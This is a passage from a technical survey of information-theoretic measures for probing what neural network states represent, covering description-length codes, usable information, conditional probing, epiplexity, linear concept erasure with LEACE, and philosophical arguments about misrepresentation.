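On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because only real tags depend on context. But the random tags took far more bits to encode. The variational method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. On layer 1, it left hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones.

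Part of this gap comes from the labels rather than from ELMo. If a text contains 40,000 distinct words and each random tag carries 4 bits, the table of tags alone takes 160 kilobits. Blier and Ollivier's counting argument for random labels implies that almost no such table has a much shorter description, even for a receiver who has the states. Real tags follow rules, so they would probably take fewer bits to send given any state that makes words easy to identify. Comparing the same labels across states is more informative.

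On that comparison, layer 1 is best for real parts of speech, with the shortest code at 85 kilobits, against 103 for layer 2. Selectivity was higher for layer 2. Subtracting the code length for real labels from the code length for random ones also puts layer 2 ahead, with a difference of 509 kilobits against 385 for layer 1. The rankings differ because selectivity is higher when a layer makes words hard to identify, and it is not obvious why that should count in the layer's favour.

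Voita and Titov tried ten probe sizes. The variational code for real tags on layer 2 stayed between 99 and 103 kilobits, while on layer 0 accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones in eight of the ten settings. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy also changed with the random seed, but their code lengths stayed well separated. Code lengths for the random tags were less stable, ranging from 611 to 875 kilobits on layer 2. Those for a real feature that is hard to read might also vary more.

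They also compared ELMo with a copy whose weights above layer 0 were random. Code length distinguished the two networks, which total mutual information can't be expected to do. For part-of-speech labels in a larger corpus, the online code was 192 kilobits long using layer 1 of the trained model and 294 using the untrained one, although the accuracies were close (97.8% and 95.7%). Across seven tasks, the trained model nearly always had the shorter code. The exception was coreference, deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. On layer 2, the trained model's variational code was slightly longer than the untrained model's (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), but its online code was clearly shorter (55 against 65). So the choice of code can change which network seems to represent a feature better.

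### The link to Kolmogorov complexity

Like a compressed file and its decompressor, the transmitted bits and a routine that contains the training procedure make a program, which prints the labels from the states. Up to the length of that routine,

K(labels | states) ≤ L

A short code proves that the labels have a short description given the states. Such a description may exist even when one probe gives a long code, because a different probe might need far fewer bits.

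How many bits the states save depends on the baseline. Suppose a feature is present in 5% of 10,000 examples. A uniform code for the labels takes 10,000 bits, but a code that uses their frequencies takes about 2,860. A probe that ignores the states and always predicts a 5% probability would therefore appear to save over 7,000 bits compared with the uniform code. Voita and Titov report compression ratios relative to a uniform code, so their ratios include whatever the tag frequencies alone would save.

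Blier and Ollivier propose using K(labels) − K(labels | states) in place of mutual information when there is no true distribution. The saving isn't a lower bound on this difference, because even the frequency code gives only an upper bound on K(labels). The same limitation applies to file compressors.

The guarantee is much stronger if the labels are independent draws from a known distribution. The average saving, compared with the n × H(Z) bits that the labels need alone, then can't exceed n × I(Z;S), as with the probe bound. A large saving is also unlikely to be luck. If the labels are fair coin tosses unrelated to the states, a code fixed in advance has at most a 2⁻ᵈ chance of saving d bits or more. The chance of saving 20 bits is therefore less than one in a million, and using state B in the example saved 965. The online code doesn't need a separate test set for this, because it encodes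 each label before the probe trains on it.

### Bayesian mutual information

Pimentel and Cotterell prefer to look at the learning curve rather than its sum. They imagine an agent who has seen N labelled examples and predicts a new label twice, first from the label frequencies alone and then with the state as well. *Bayesian mutual information* is the cross-entropy of the first prediction minus that of the second, the same score as in their earlier example of the two coins. In the table above, it would be 0.90 bits for state A and 0.50 bits for state B after 400 examples. Adding up its values as N grows gives the online code's total saving over a baseline that also learns the label frequencies as it goes.

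Unlike Shannon's measure, this one can increase through processing or when the agent sees more data. In the earlier example of two bits and a coin toss, an agent limited to linear predictors gains nothing from the two bits. If the next layer compares them and stores the result, the agent can gain the full bit. This fits the ordinary view that the layer has done something useful.

The measure can be negative with real data too. Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on amounts of data ranging from one example to a whole corpus, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. With little data, probes given the states of BERT and similar models predicted English dependency labels less well than the label frequencies alone did, while probes given the simpler fastText vectors predicted them better. They attribute the negative values to overfitting. Their approximation may also contribute, because it used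 only the most probable set of weights, whereas a fully Bayesian agent would average over many sets and probably be less overconfident.

With unlimited data, Bayesian mutual information converges to I(Z;S) if the true distribution is among those the agent considers possible. If each model's states identify the whole sentence, the models' curves would then converge to the same value and differ only in how fast they reach it, so a comparison between the models depends on N.

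### How many labels to send

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, showed that the ranking of two representations can reverse as the amount of data changes. In their example, each input is a string of bits, and its label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain fixed positions are 1. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, and the other is the raw input.

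Suppose the input has 100 bits and the noisy copy is right 90% of the time. Encoding each label from the noisy copy takes about 0.47 bits. A learner that encodes the labels from the raw input by solving linear equations needs 1 bit for each example that gives it a new equation, up to 100 bits, and then predicts every label perfectly. The noisy copy therefore gives a shorter code for 50 labels (about 23 bits against 50), but the raw input gives a shorter code for 1,000 (100 bits against about 470).

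The ranking of ELMo's layers also changed with the number of labels. With 461 labels, the code from layer 0 was 12% shorter than the code from layer 1, but with 474,838 labels it was 76% longer. Voita and Titov's finding that layer 1 is best therefore depends on their sample size as well as on ELMo.

Large samples can also hide a difference in code length. If the sender in the earlier example transmits 100,000 more labels at 0.10 bits each, the totals become 10,264 and 10,635 bits. The larger total was 2.4 times the smaller one, but now it is less than 4% larger.

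Whitney and colleagues propose to fix a target loss ε instead and count only the loss above it. Their *surplus description length* is

SDL = Σ max(0, loss after i examples − ε)

With ε = 0.10, the method assigns 104 bits to state A and 475 bits to state B, and more data doesn't change either number. If the probe never reaches the target, the method returns only a lower bound, which shows that the data are insufficient. With 461 labels, it returned only lower bounds for all three ELMo layers. With the full set, the probe reached the target after about 238,000 labels on layer 1, only at the end on layer 2, and never on layer 0.

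Pimentel and Cotterell object that the surplus also grows without limit as data accumulate. Their argument applies when the baseline is the exact entropy, because each new example determines the probe's continuous weights more precisely. In the standard theory that Blier and Ollivier cite, every doubling of the data adds half a bit per weight. A target above the lowest loss the probe can reach avoids this growth, but the choice of target can change the ranking. In the parity example, the noisy copy is better for any target it can meet quickly, but it can never meet a target below 0.47 bits.

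### The choice of learner and prior

The parity example depends on a learner that solves equations. Neural probes trained by gradient descent usually have great difficulty with parities of many bits, so most probes would still need about 1 bit per label, and the raw input would look useless at any sample size. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that all these measures depend on the learning algorithm and its settings, and suggest combining several algorithms.

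Large probes are also at a disadvantage because their early mistakes lengthen the code. In one of Blier and Ollivier's experiments on CIFAR-10, a network predicted new labels better than chance after about 1,000 examples, but its early mistakes had added so many bits that its total code length fell below that of the uniform code only after 5,000. They reduced the problem by letting the sender switch between models. Without switching, a researcher may underrate a state if it takes a large probe to extract its information.

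The length of a variational code also depends on the prior. If an activation is divided by ten, the probe needs a weight ten times as large to make the same predictions. Under the Gaussian prior used earlier, the weight of 1 ± 0.1 took 3.3 bits to encode, but a weight of 10 ± 1 takes 72. Because the rescaling is injective, it leaves mutual information unchanged, yet it makes the code for the same rule over 20 times as long. Training β would reduce this penalty, and researchers can first rescale all activations to a common range, but this is another choice that affects the result.

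*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes the prior in such codes as "seemingly arbitrary" and looks for codes that depend less on it. It proves that an asymptotically optimal family of variational codes exists for Transformer encoders. Such asymptotic results usually leave a constant unspecified, as the invariance theorem does. With a few thousand labels, that constant can easily exceed the difference in code length between two layers.

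## Information that a limited observer can use

The length of a code for labels depends on how well a probe can eventually read a feature and on how many labels it needs to learn to do so. *Usable information*, or V-information, leaves out the number of labels needed. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) choose a class of predictors in advance and measure how much seeing a variable improves the best predictions that class can make.

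### The predictive family

Xu and colleagues call the class a *predictive family*, written V. Each predictor f in the family receives either a state s or a blank, ∅, which stands for having no state to look at. It then gives a probability to every value of the feature. A family might contain all linear probes, all neural networks of a certain size, or every possible function. The *predictive entropy* is the lowest average penalty that predictors in the family can reach or approach:

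H_V(Z|∅) = lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](z), over all f in V

H_V(Z|S) = lowest average of −log₂ f[s](z), over all f in V

Usable information is the difference between the two:

I_V(S→Z) = H_V(Z|∅) − H_V(Z|S)

The family must also satisfy *optional ignorance*. For any probabilities that one of its predictors can output, the family must contain a predictor that outputs them for every input. Linear probes meet this condition because their weights can be zero. Without it, usable information could be negative. Suppose an internal bit matches a feature 90% of the time, and the only predictor allowed to use the bit puts 99.99% on the value it shows. That predictor's average loss is 1.33 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing fifty-fifty, so the usable information would be −0.33 bits. If the observer may ignore the bit and guess fifty-fifty, the usable information is 0.

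Usable information does not reflect the difference in code length between states A and B in the code-length example. The code for B was 2.4 times as long as the code for A, but both states carry 0.90 bits of usable information if the family can do no better than the final probes, which lost 0.10 bits per label.

### Decryption and one-way functions

Xu and colleagues' main example is RSA, a widely used encryption scheme in which anyone may know the public key. A toy version uses the primes 3 and 11, whose product is 33. To send the number 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64 and divides by 33, leaving the remainder 31. Someone who has factored 33 can work out the decryption exponent, 7, and recover the 4 by dividing 31⁷ by 33 and taking the remainder. Real keys use primes that are hundreds of digits long, and no known method can factor their product in practical time on an ordinary computer.

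Encrypting a message with a fixed key does not change its mutual information with any label, such as its topic. But an ordinary text classifier can predict the topic from the plain text and can do little better than guess from the ciphertext. Relative to a family of such classifiers, decryption raises the usable information about the topic from about zero. By the data-processing inequality, decryption cannot raise the mutual information.

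The example works only if the family excludes predictors with the private key built in. Such a predictor would be short and fast, and the definition uses the best predictor in the family, however hard it is to find. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that V-information limits how long a predictor can take to run, but not how long it takes someone to find it.

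A neural network can create usable information much more simply, for instance by comparing the two bits in the earlier coin-toss example so that a linear probe can read the result. Usable information can therefore differ between layers, and between trained and untrained networks, even when total mutual information is the same.

Xu and colleagues showed a similar difference with 20-frame videos of two moving handwritten digits. In one version the digits moved deterministically, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information. When the researchers restricted the predictors to one type of image-generating network, usable information tended to fall as frames grew further apart. An algorithm that linked the most informative pairs could recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart.

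Usable information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Multiplying two large random primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is thought to be infeasible. For predictors that run in a practical time, the primes therefore carry far more usable information about the product than the product carries about the primes. This asymmetry comes from the difficulty of the computation, so it does not solve the earlier problem that mutual information treats a map and its coastline alike. Predicting either one from the other is about equally easy, so usable information would be high in both directions.

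### Two special cases

If the family contains every function, the best predictor gives the true probabilities, and usable information equals mutual information.

The other case applies to features that are numbers, such as an object's position. Suppose every predictor outputs a bell curve with a fixed variance of ½, centred on a linear function of the state. The penalty in nats is then the squared error plus a constant, and the usable information is

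I_V(S→Z) = R² × Var(Z)

where R² is the share of the feature's variance that linear regression explains.

When the predictors are bell curves of fixed width, usable information depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose an activation and a position are jointly Gaussian with an R² of 0.5, and the position has a variance of 1 square metre. Their mutual information is 0.35 nats and their usable information is 0.5 nats. If the position is measured in centimetres, its variance becomes 10,000 and the usable information rises to 5,000 nats, while the mutual information stays at 0.35. The usable information rises because the errors are larger in centimetres but the curves cannot widen to match, so predicting without the activation incurs a much larger penalty.

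Usable information is a lower bound on mutual information if the family of predictors includes one that ignores the state and gives the feature's true base rates. In that case H_V(Z|∅) equals H(Z), and H_V(Z|S) can't be lower than H(Z|S). Without such a predictor, usable information can exceed mutual information. The family of linear probes for a feature with a few possible values includes one, so the usual probe score, H(Z) minus cross-entropy, estimates the usable information for linear probes.

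### The sampling guarantee

To estimate usable information, researchers find the predictors in the family that do best on a sample, first without the states and then with them, and subtract. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error of this estimate is at most

4R + 2B √( 2 ln(1/δ) / N )

N is the number of independent examples, and every log probability in the family must lie between −B and B. R is the family's *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how closely, on average, the best-matching predictor's log probabilities follow random plus or minus signs attached to the examples. A family that can fit any pattern has a large R.

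If we clip probabilities at 0.01, as in the earlier certificate, B is 6.64 bits. For 95% confidence and 10,000 examples, the second term is 0.36 bits. If the family contains 1,000 predictors, a standard bound limits the first term to 0.99 bits. The total is 1.35 bits, which is too large to be useful for a binary feature, whose entropy is at most 1 bit. With a million examples, the total falls to 0.13 bits.

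The earlier probe certificate was much tighter, but it gave only a lower bound on the information and required a probe fixed in advance. This guarantee gives both upper and lower bounds and lets researchers choose the predictor after seeing the data. A low estimate can therefore support the claim that no predictor in the family can recover the feature, whereas no method can provide a general guarantee of this kind for mutual information. The guarantee assumes that the search found the best predictor. This is reasonable for linear probes, whose cross-entropy has no local minima worse than the global minimum, but training a deep probe may fail to find the best predictor.

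### The choice of family

The main objection to usable information is that its value can change completely when the family changes. The table gives the usable information, in bits, about a feature with two equally likely values.

| State | Linear probes | Small neural networks | All fast programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit that matches the feature 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Two bits that must be compared | 0 | 1 | 1 |
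| Copy encrypted with a fixed key | about 0 | about 0 | 1 |

The first state is better than the second for linear probes and worse for small networks, so the family can also reverse a ranking.

Usable information also depends on the code, unlike mutual information, whose independence from the code made it attractive for Flint's container. A memory of three cells can record eight positions using any of 40,320 codes, all of which carry 1 bit about whether the object is in the left or right half. We can picture the eight memory patterns as the corners of a cube, four for each half. A linear probe gets the full bit if a flat plane separates the two groups of corners, as it does for 8,064 of the codes. The probe gets nothing if the groups have the same centre, as they do for 4,608 codes, and it gets part of the bit for the other 27,648.

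One argument for using linear probes is that neural networks tend to represent information in a form that a linear function can read. In most networks the last layer is linear, apart from turning its outputs into probabilities, so the layers before it have to make the answer linearly readable. This is a good argument for probing the state just before the last layer, but a weaker one for probing earlier layers, because nonlinear computation follows them.

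Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, treat the family of predictors as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a feature. One such hypothesis is that distances between words in a syntax tree match distances between the network's states for those words after a linear transformation. On this view, it is acceptable for the score to depend on the family, because a high score supports a specific claim about the encoding. A low score counts against that claim, but not against other encodings.

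### Information beyond a baseline

Hewitt and colleagues also changed the baseline comparison. Researchers often probe a state and a simpler baseline, such as the word alone, then subtract the baseline's score from the state's. This can make a useful state look bad. Suppose a part-of-speech tag has 3 bits of entropy, the word alone provides 2.6, and a state contains only the remaining 0.4, which depend on context. Subtracting gives 0.4 − 2.6 = −2.2 bits, although the state contains exactly the information the word lacks.

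*Conditional probing* gives both probes the baseline B:

I_V(S→Z|B) = H_V(Z|B) − H_V(Z|B,S)

One probe receives the baseline with zeros in place of the state, and the other receives the baseline and the state. In the example, the result is 0.4 bits.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on ELMo, with its context-free layer as the baseline. The table gives the results in bits.

| Feature | Layer 1, subtracted | Layer 2, subtracted | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
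|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, detailed tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, conditioning on the word reduces layer 1's lead over layer 2 from 0.04 bits to 0.02 or less, so most of the apparent loss in layer 2 was information that the word already provided. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, conditional probing showed that the part-of-speech information not available from the word persists much deeper into the network, whereas subtraction had suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers.

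These differences are small, and the sentiment row suggests how large the errors are. In theory the conditional value can't be lower than the subtracted one, because a probe that receives both inputs can ignore the baseline. The estimate for layer 1 is still 0.01 bits lower, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between layers doesn't mean much.

Conditional probing gives a state no credit for repeating information in its baseline, but researchers still have to choose the family of probes. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoid claiming that any family is the correct one.

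### Probes built like the model's next component

A more direct way to choose the family of probes is to base it on the model itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have the same architecture as the component that receives the state. The probe's score then estimates the most information that such a component could extract from the state under any choice of weights.

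They applied the principle to *attention heads*, which are the only components of a transformer that combine information from several words. From the states rᵢ and rⱼ of two words, a head computes a score and turns the scores for each word into weights that add up to 1:

αᵢⱼ = (K rᵢ)ᵀ (Q rⱼ), wᵢⱼ = e^αᵢⱼ / Σₖ e^αᵢₖ

The feature was the sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. A ten-word sentence has a billion possible trees, or about 30 bits if they are all equally likely. The probe gives each tree a probability proportional to the product of the weights on its links, and a matrix formula adds up the products for all possible trees without listing them. Pimentel and colleagues started with random matrices K and Q and trained them to predict the correct trees, leaving the language model unchanged.

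| Model | Best layer | Extracted by the probe | Share of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 bits | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 bits | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 bits | 82% |

The total, 31.2 bits per English sentence, is the same for all three models because it estimates the information in the sentence itself. A deep network produced this estimate, so if the network missed some of the information, the true shares are lower. A more restricted probe, with K equal to Q as in some earlier work, recovered only 23 bits. The pattern was similar in Basque, Tamil and Turkish. The probe could not extract most of the tree from an untrained transformer.

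Of the three replies, this one gives the best reason for choosing a particular family, because it ties the measure to computation the model can perform. The choice of component still matters, since several heads together, or a head followed by further layers, could extract information that a single head misses. A high score shows only what a head could do. When Pimentel and colleagues used the weights of BERT's own heads, none of the results closely resembled syntax trees, so determining whether the model uses the tree requires other evidence.

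### Stitching two networks together

A fixed family can also help decide whether two networks have similar internal states. In *model stitching*, researchers train a simple map from a state S₁ of one network to the format of a state S₂ in another, then run the second network's remaining layers on the result. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that the increase in loss, compared with running those layers on S₂, is the usable information about the label that S₂ adds to S₁. The family here contains the remaining layers, either alone or preceded by one of the permitted maps. If the second network's loss is 0.30 bits with S₂ and 0.45 bits with the best mapped version of S₁, S₂ adds 0.15 bits.

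Stitching can work well in one direction and poorly in the other, so Almudévar and Ortega require it to work well both ways before they call two states *functionally similar* for a task. They call two states *representationally similar* if each can reconstruct the other through maps in the family. If the family is closed under composition, perfect representational similarity guarantees functional similarity for every task that the input determines. Functional similarity for a task does not guarantee representational similarity, because two networks can give the same answers while differing in everything irrelevant to the task.

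In tests on 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers, stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other. Allowing rescaling as well as rotation improved reconstruction for every pair, and allowing any linear map with an offset improved it further. Functional similarity was often high even when representational similarity was low. So two states can provide the same usable information about a label without encoding it in the same way.

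Almudévar and Ortega also compared their measure with three standard scores for the similarity of activations. When rotation and rescaling were allowed, their measure closely tracked CKA (R² = 0.937) and RSA (0.912), but not SVCCA as closely (0.650). Researchers who report CKA may therefore be measuring reconstruction by a restricted family without having explicitly chosen one. The comparison used only fully connected networks, and the study did not include transformers.

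### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues wanted to measure how much structure a learner with limited computing time can find in data. Their measure, *epiplexity*, starts from the two-part code described earlier. Among all programs that can compute probabilities for the data X, and generate samples of it, within a time limit T, they choose the program P that minimises

|P| + average of log₂( 1 / P(X) )

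The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of the chosen program. The *time-bounded entropy* H_T(X) is the number of bits still needed to specify the data once that program is given. It measures how much of the data looks random to an observer limited to time T.

A pseudorandom generator shows how time-bounded entropy and epiplexity differ from Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose someone picks a 128-bit seed at random and a secure generator stretches it to a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is 128 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 128 bits plus the length of the generator. But an observer with limited time who does not know the seed can't predict the output. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output's time-bounded entropy is nearly a million bits and its epiplexity is close to a small constant.

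Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks, because nobody can search all programs. Their simpler method measures the area under the loss curve above its final level, the same calculation that gave 104 bits for state A and 475 for state B. They interpret this area as structure that the model has absorbed, whereas Whitney and colleagues use it to measure how hard a representation is to read.

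This estimate is heuristic because it subtracts one upper bound from another. A more rigorous method trains a *student* network on data generated by a *teacher* network and adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between them, which gives an actual code for the student. This method is two to ten times slower. The simpler estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods usually rank similar data sets in much the same order.

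One experiment used cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is 0 or 1 and a fixed rule sets its next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Language models had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 updates.

- Under rule 15, the loss fell quickly to its minimum, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low.
- Under rule 30, the loss did not improve. The output looked random, and epiplexity was again low.
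- Under rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training, which gave high epiplexity and a moderate amount of apparent randomness.

Among natural data, a collection of web text had more epiplexity than chess games, and small photographs had the least. The photographs contained the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was unpredictable detail.

Epiplexity measures structure "irrespective of its content", as Finzi and colleagues put it. It is the length of a program, and two programs of equal length can describe different things. In another experiment, they trained models on chess games written with either the moves or the final board first. Putting the board first gave higher epiplexity. After further training, both groups of models solved chess puzzles equally well, but the board-first group was better at evaluating positions. The epiplexity values alone would not have shown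 that either group had learned anything about positions.

Neither a high nor a low value of *conditional epiplexity*, the length of the chosen program for predicting the labels from the states, shows that a state represents the feature. A high value means that reading the feature takes a complicated program. The value is low when the state copies the feature, but also when the state is unrelated to it, because the best program for an unrelated state just guesses. Time-bounded entropy distinguishes these two cases. It is about 0 bits per label for the copy and, if the feature is a fair coin toss, 1 bit for the unrelated state.

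### Absence for linear readers

Once we choose a family of probes, we can sometimes prove that none of them can extract a given feature from a state. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that a linear probe predicts a feature no better with the state than without it exactly when the average state is the same for every value of the feature.

A linear probe's average output over the states that share a feature value equals its output on the average of those states. For a convex penalty such as cross-entropy, replacing each of those outputs with their average can't increase the mean penalty. So the probe does at least as well if we replace each state with the average state for its feature value. If those averages are all equal, the probe then gives the same output every time, so it can't beat a probe that ignores the state. Conversely, if the averages differ, a small weight in the direction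 of the difference improves the predictions.

For instance, the activation in the earlier example is −1, 0 or 1, and the feature is present whenever the activation is not 0. The average activation is 0 whether the feature is present or absent, so a linear probe gets none of the 0.92 bits.

LEACE is a method for editing states until they meet this condition, with the smallest possible average squared change:

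r(s) = s − W⁺PW(s − average state)

W rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that are correlated with the feature, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Suppose a feature is +1 or −1 equally often, one activation is the feature plus noise with a variance of 1, and a second activation is the same noise alone. LEACE subtracts their difference from the first activation, which leaves only the noise in both. Setting the first activation to zero would also prevent linear probes from predicting the feature, but the average squared change would be twice as large.

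Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's states for short biographies. Linear classifiers then predicted gender no better than chance, while their accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used the same method to remove a measure of spatial extent. A linear probe's R² fell from 0.903 to about zero, but LEACE's guarantee against linear prediction covered only the average of each input's token states, not the individual states.

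Even for linear readers, the guarantee concerns average penalties. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be informative, as measured by AUROC, when the average activation is the same with and without the feature. Suppose an activation is always 0 when the feature is absent, and when it is present, the activation is 1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so no linear probe can reduce the cross-entropy. But a random case with the feature has a higher activation than one without it 90% of the time, and if the feature is present half the time, a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of cases correctly.

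A feature can also be unreadable overall but readable within groups. Suppose an activation is +1 for female nurses and male surgeons and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons, with all four groups equally common. The average activation is 0 for both genders, but anyone who also knows the profession can determine the gender exactly from the activation.

### Absence for stronger readers

Xu and colleagues used three data sets common in fairness research to test methods that train a network to hide a sensitive attribute from an adversary. The methods worked well against the type of adversary used in training, but other types of neural network could extract more information about the attribute.

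One response is to test the edited states with several kinds of reader. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) used a five-layer network for its main tests and then tried three other kinds. On biographies, where always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.7% of the time, the three scored between 54.3% and 56.8%. On another data set, with a baseline of 50.1%, a simple nearest-neighbour method detected more leakage than a four-layer network, scoring 57.3% against the network's 52.9%.

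Stronger erasure can also remove more of the state. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) pushed probe accuracy close to chance in some settings, and the feature became harder to recover as the method preserved fewer dimensions. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) found backfiring effects in every eraser it tested that was designed against quadratic readers. It urges caution with such erasers and recommends LEACE as a reliable way to make features harder to learn.

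Cryptography suggests that no practical set of tests can establish absence in general. Suppose a state contains a random 128-bit pattern and one further bit, and consider two networks:

- In the first, a cipher encrypts the pattern with a secret key, and the further bit equals the feature if the ciphertext starts with 0 and its opposite if it starts with 1.
- In the second, the further bit is a fresh coin toss.

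If the feature is a fair coin toss independent of the pattern, the state carries 1 bit about it in the first network and 0 bits in the second. If a probe trained without the key predicted the feature noticeably better than chance in the first network, it would distinguish the cipher's output from random bits. If the cipher is secure, no probe that runs in a practical time can do this with any number of examples a researcher could realistically collect.

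The obstacle here is computation, not the number of examples. Each of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys gives one decrypting predictor. With a million examples, the sampling guarantee bounds the error for this whole family at 0.39 bits, which is small enough to distinguish 1 bit from 0. But finding the best predictor would mean searching through the keys, which is as impractical as it was for the encrypted novel.

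The argument assumes that secure ciphers exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The state it describes is also built deliberately, and ordinary training may never produce one like it. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a network trained under linear erasure would learn to encode the erased feature nonlinearly. They conjecture that blocking every nonlinear reader without damaging the state is intractable unless we know in detail how the data arose. If later layers of the first network decrypted the bit, the key would have to be somewhere in their weights, so a researcher would probably be more likely to find the feature by studying those layers than by probing the state.

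## Which feature is represented, and whether the representation can be wrong

Usable information takes the reader of a state into account, but it still measures only an amount of information. When researchers claim that a state represents an object's position, they usually imply that the state is about position rather than something correlated with it, and that the state could be wrong. Philosophers have long argued that no amount of shared information establishes either claim.

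### Prism glasses

Baker and colleagues compare two people looking at the world, one of them through prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first, the wearer reaches to the left for objects on the right. It is natural to say that the wearer's visual system misrepresents where things are, yet both people's internal states depend equally strongly on the scene. The argument has five steps:

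1. Relabelling a system's states leaves mutual information unchanged.
2. The glasses swap the state that a cup on the left used to cause with the state that a cup on the right used to cause.
3. Both people's states therefore share the same information with the cup's position.
4. The wearer misrepresents the position, and the other person does not.
5. Mutual information therefore does not determine whether a state represents a feature correctly.

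If the cup is on either side equally often and each person's state distinguishes the sides with 95% reliability, both states carry 0.71 bits of information about the cup's side. But one person reaches to the correct side 95% of the time, and the other only 5%.

The fourth premise is the one open to dispute. Perhaps the swapped state now means "right" and the arm decodes it wrongly, which is close to what Baker and colleagues call misuse. On either description, we can find the error only by looking at how the rest of the system uses the state. If the wearer adapts so that the same state now sends the hand to the right, the error disappears, but the mutual information is still 0.71 bits.

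Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, reply that error is possible if a belief's content is whatever the belief is positively correlated with. A state that occurs with "left" 95% of the time means "left" and is wrong the other 5%. But if we measure the correlation while the glasses are on, the two states exchange contents, and the wearer is again right 95% of the time. This rule allows occasional mistakes but not the systematic one that the glasses cause. Measuring the correlation over the years before the glasses would give the intended answer, but that choice of reference class needs a justification.

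### Edges, textures and open shops

The other argument concerns what a state is about. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. As Baker and colleagues point out, shared information gives equal support to saying that such a cell represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a small piece of texture. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, add that activity in the eye's photoreceptors raises the probability that photons are striking the retina, but also that it is sunny and that the shops are open. The argument runs as follows:

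1. Suppose that a state represents whatever it shares information with.
2. A state that shares information with a feature usually shares some with the feature's causes, effects and other correlates.
3. The state would then represent all of them.
4. But representations are more selective. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printer's factory, to take an example from *Representation in large language models*, but it is not a map of the ink.
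5. So sharing information is not enough to make a state represent a feature.

The word "usually" is needed because dependence is not always transitive. If a state copies the first of two independent coin tosses, the state and the second toss each share 1 bit with the pair of tosses, but they share no information with each other. The argument still holds because a single unwanted correlate is enough.

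Both arguments appear in what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with the question of why a symbol means *dog* rather than *dog or blow to the head* if dogs and blows to the head can both cause it. If a state's content includes everything that can cause it, the state can't be wrong about what caused it.

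### Plural nouns and the letter s

Suppose half the nouns in a text are plural, half end in "s", and the two features agree for 90% of the nouns. The exceptions are words like "bus" and "mice". An internal bit responds only to whether a noun ends in "s". It is correct 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of number. The bit then matches the noun's number 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. It carries 0.53 bits of information about the ending and 0.32 bits about number, so a researcher who tested only for number would get a positive result.

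*Conditional mutual information* can separate the two features. We sort the nouns by one feature, measure what the bit reveals about the other within each group, and take the average. Among nouns with the same ending, the bit reveals nothing about number:

I(bit; number | ending) = 0

I(bit; ending | number) = 0.53 − 0.32 = 0.21 bits

The bit therefore carries information about number only through the ending. The next table shows what happens as exceptions become rarer.

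| Ending and number agree | Bits about ending | Bits about number | Ending, given number | Number, given ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of nouns | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, both conditional values are zero whatever the bit responds to. I(bit; ending | number) can't exceed H(ending | number), the uncertainty about the ending once we know the number, which is zero here. A bit that responded to number and ignored the spelling would produce the same data.

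The small value in the middle row, 0.02 bits, makes it look less promising than it is. A sample of 10,000 nouns would include about 100 exceptions, and the bit would match the ending on about 90 of them. It is better to examine the exceptions directly than to rely on an average that they barely affect.

Even with many exceptions, conditional mutual information favours the feature closest to the state in the causal chain. In a deterministic language model, the prompt fixes the state, so I(state; feature | prompt) is zero for every feature. If this test decided what states are about, a language model's states could be about only its text. The test shows which of two measured features a state tracks more directly, but the state may be about the more distant one.

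### Three levels of representation

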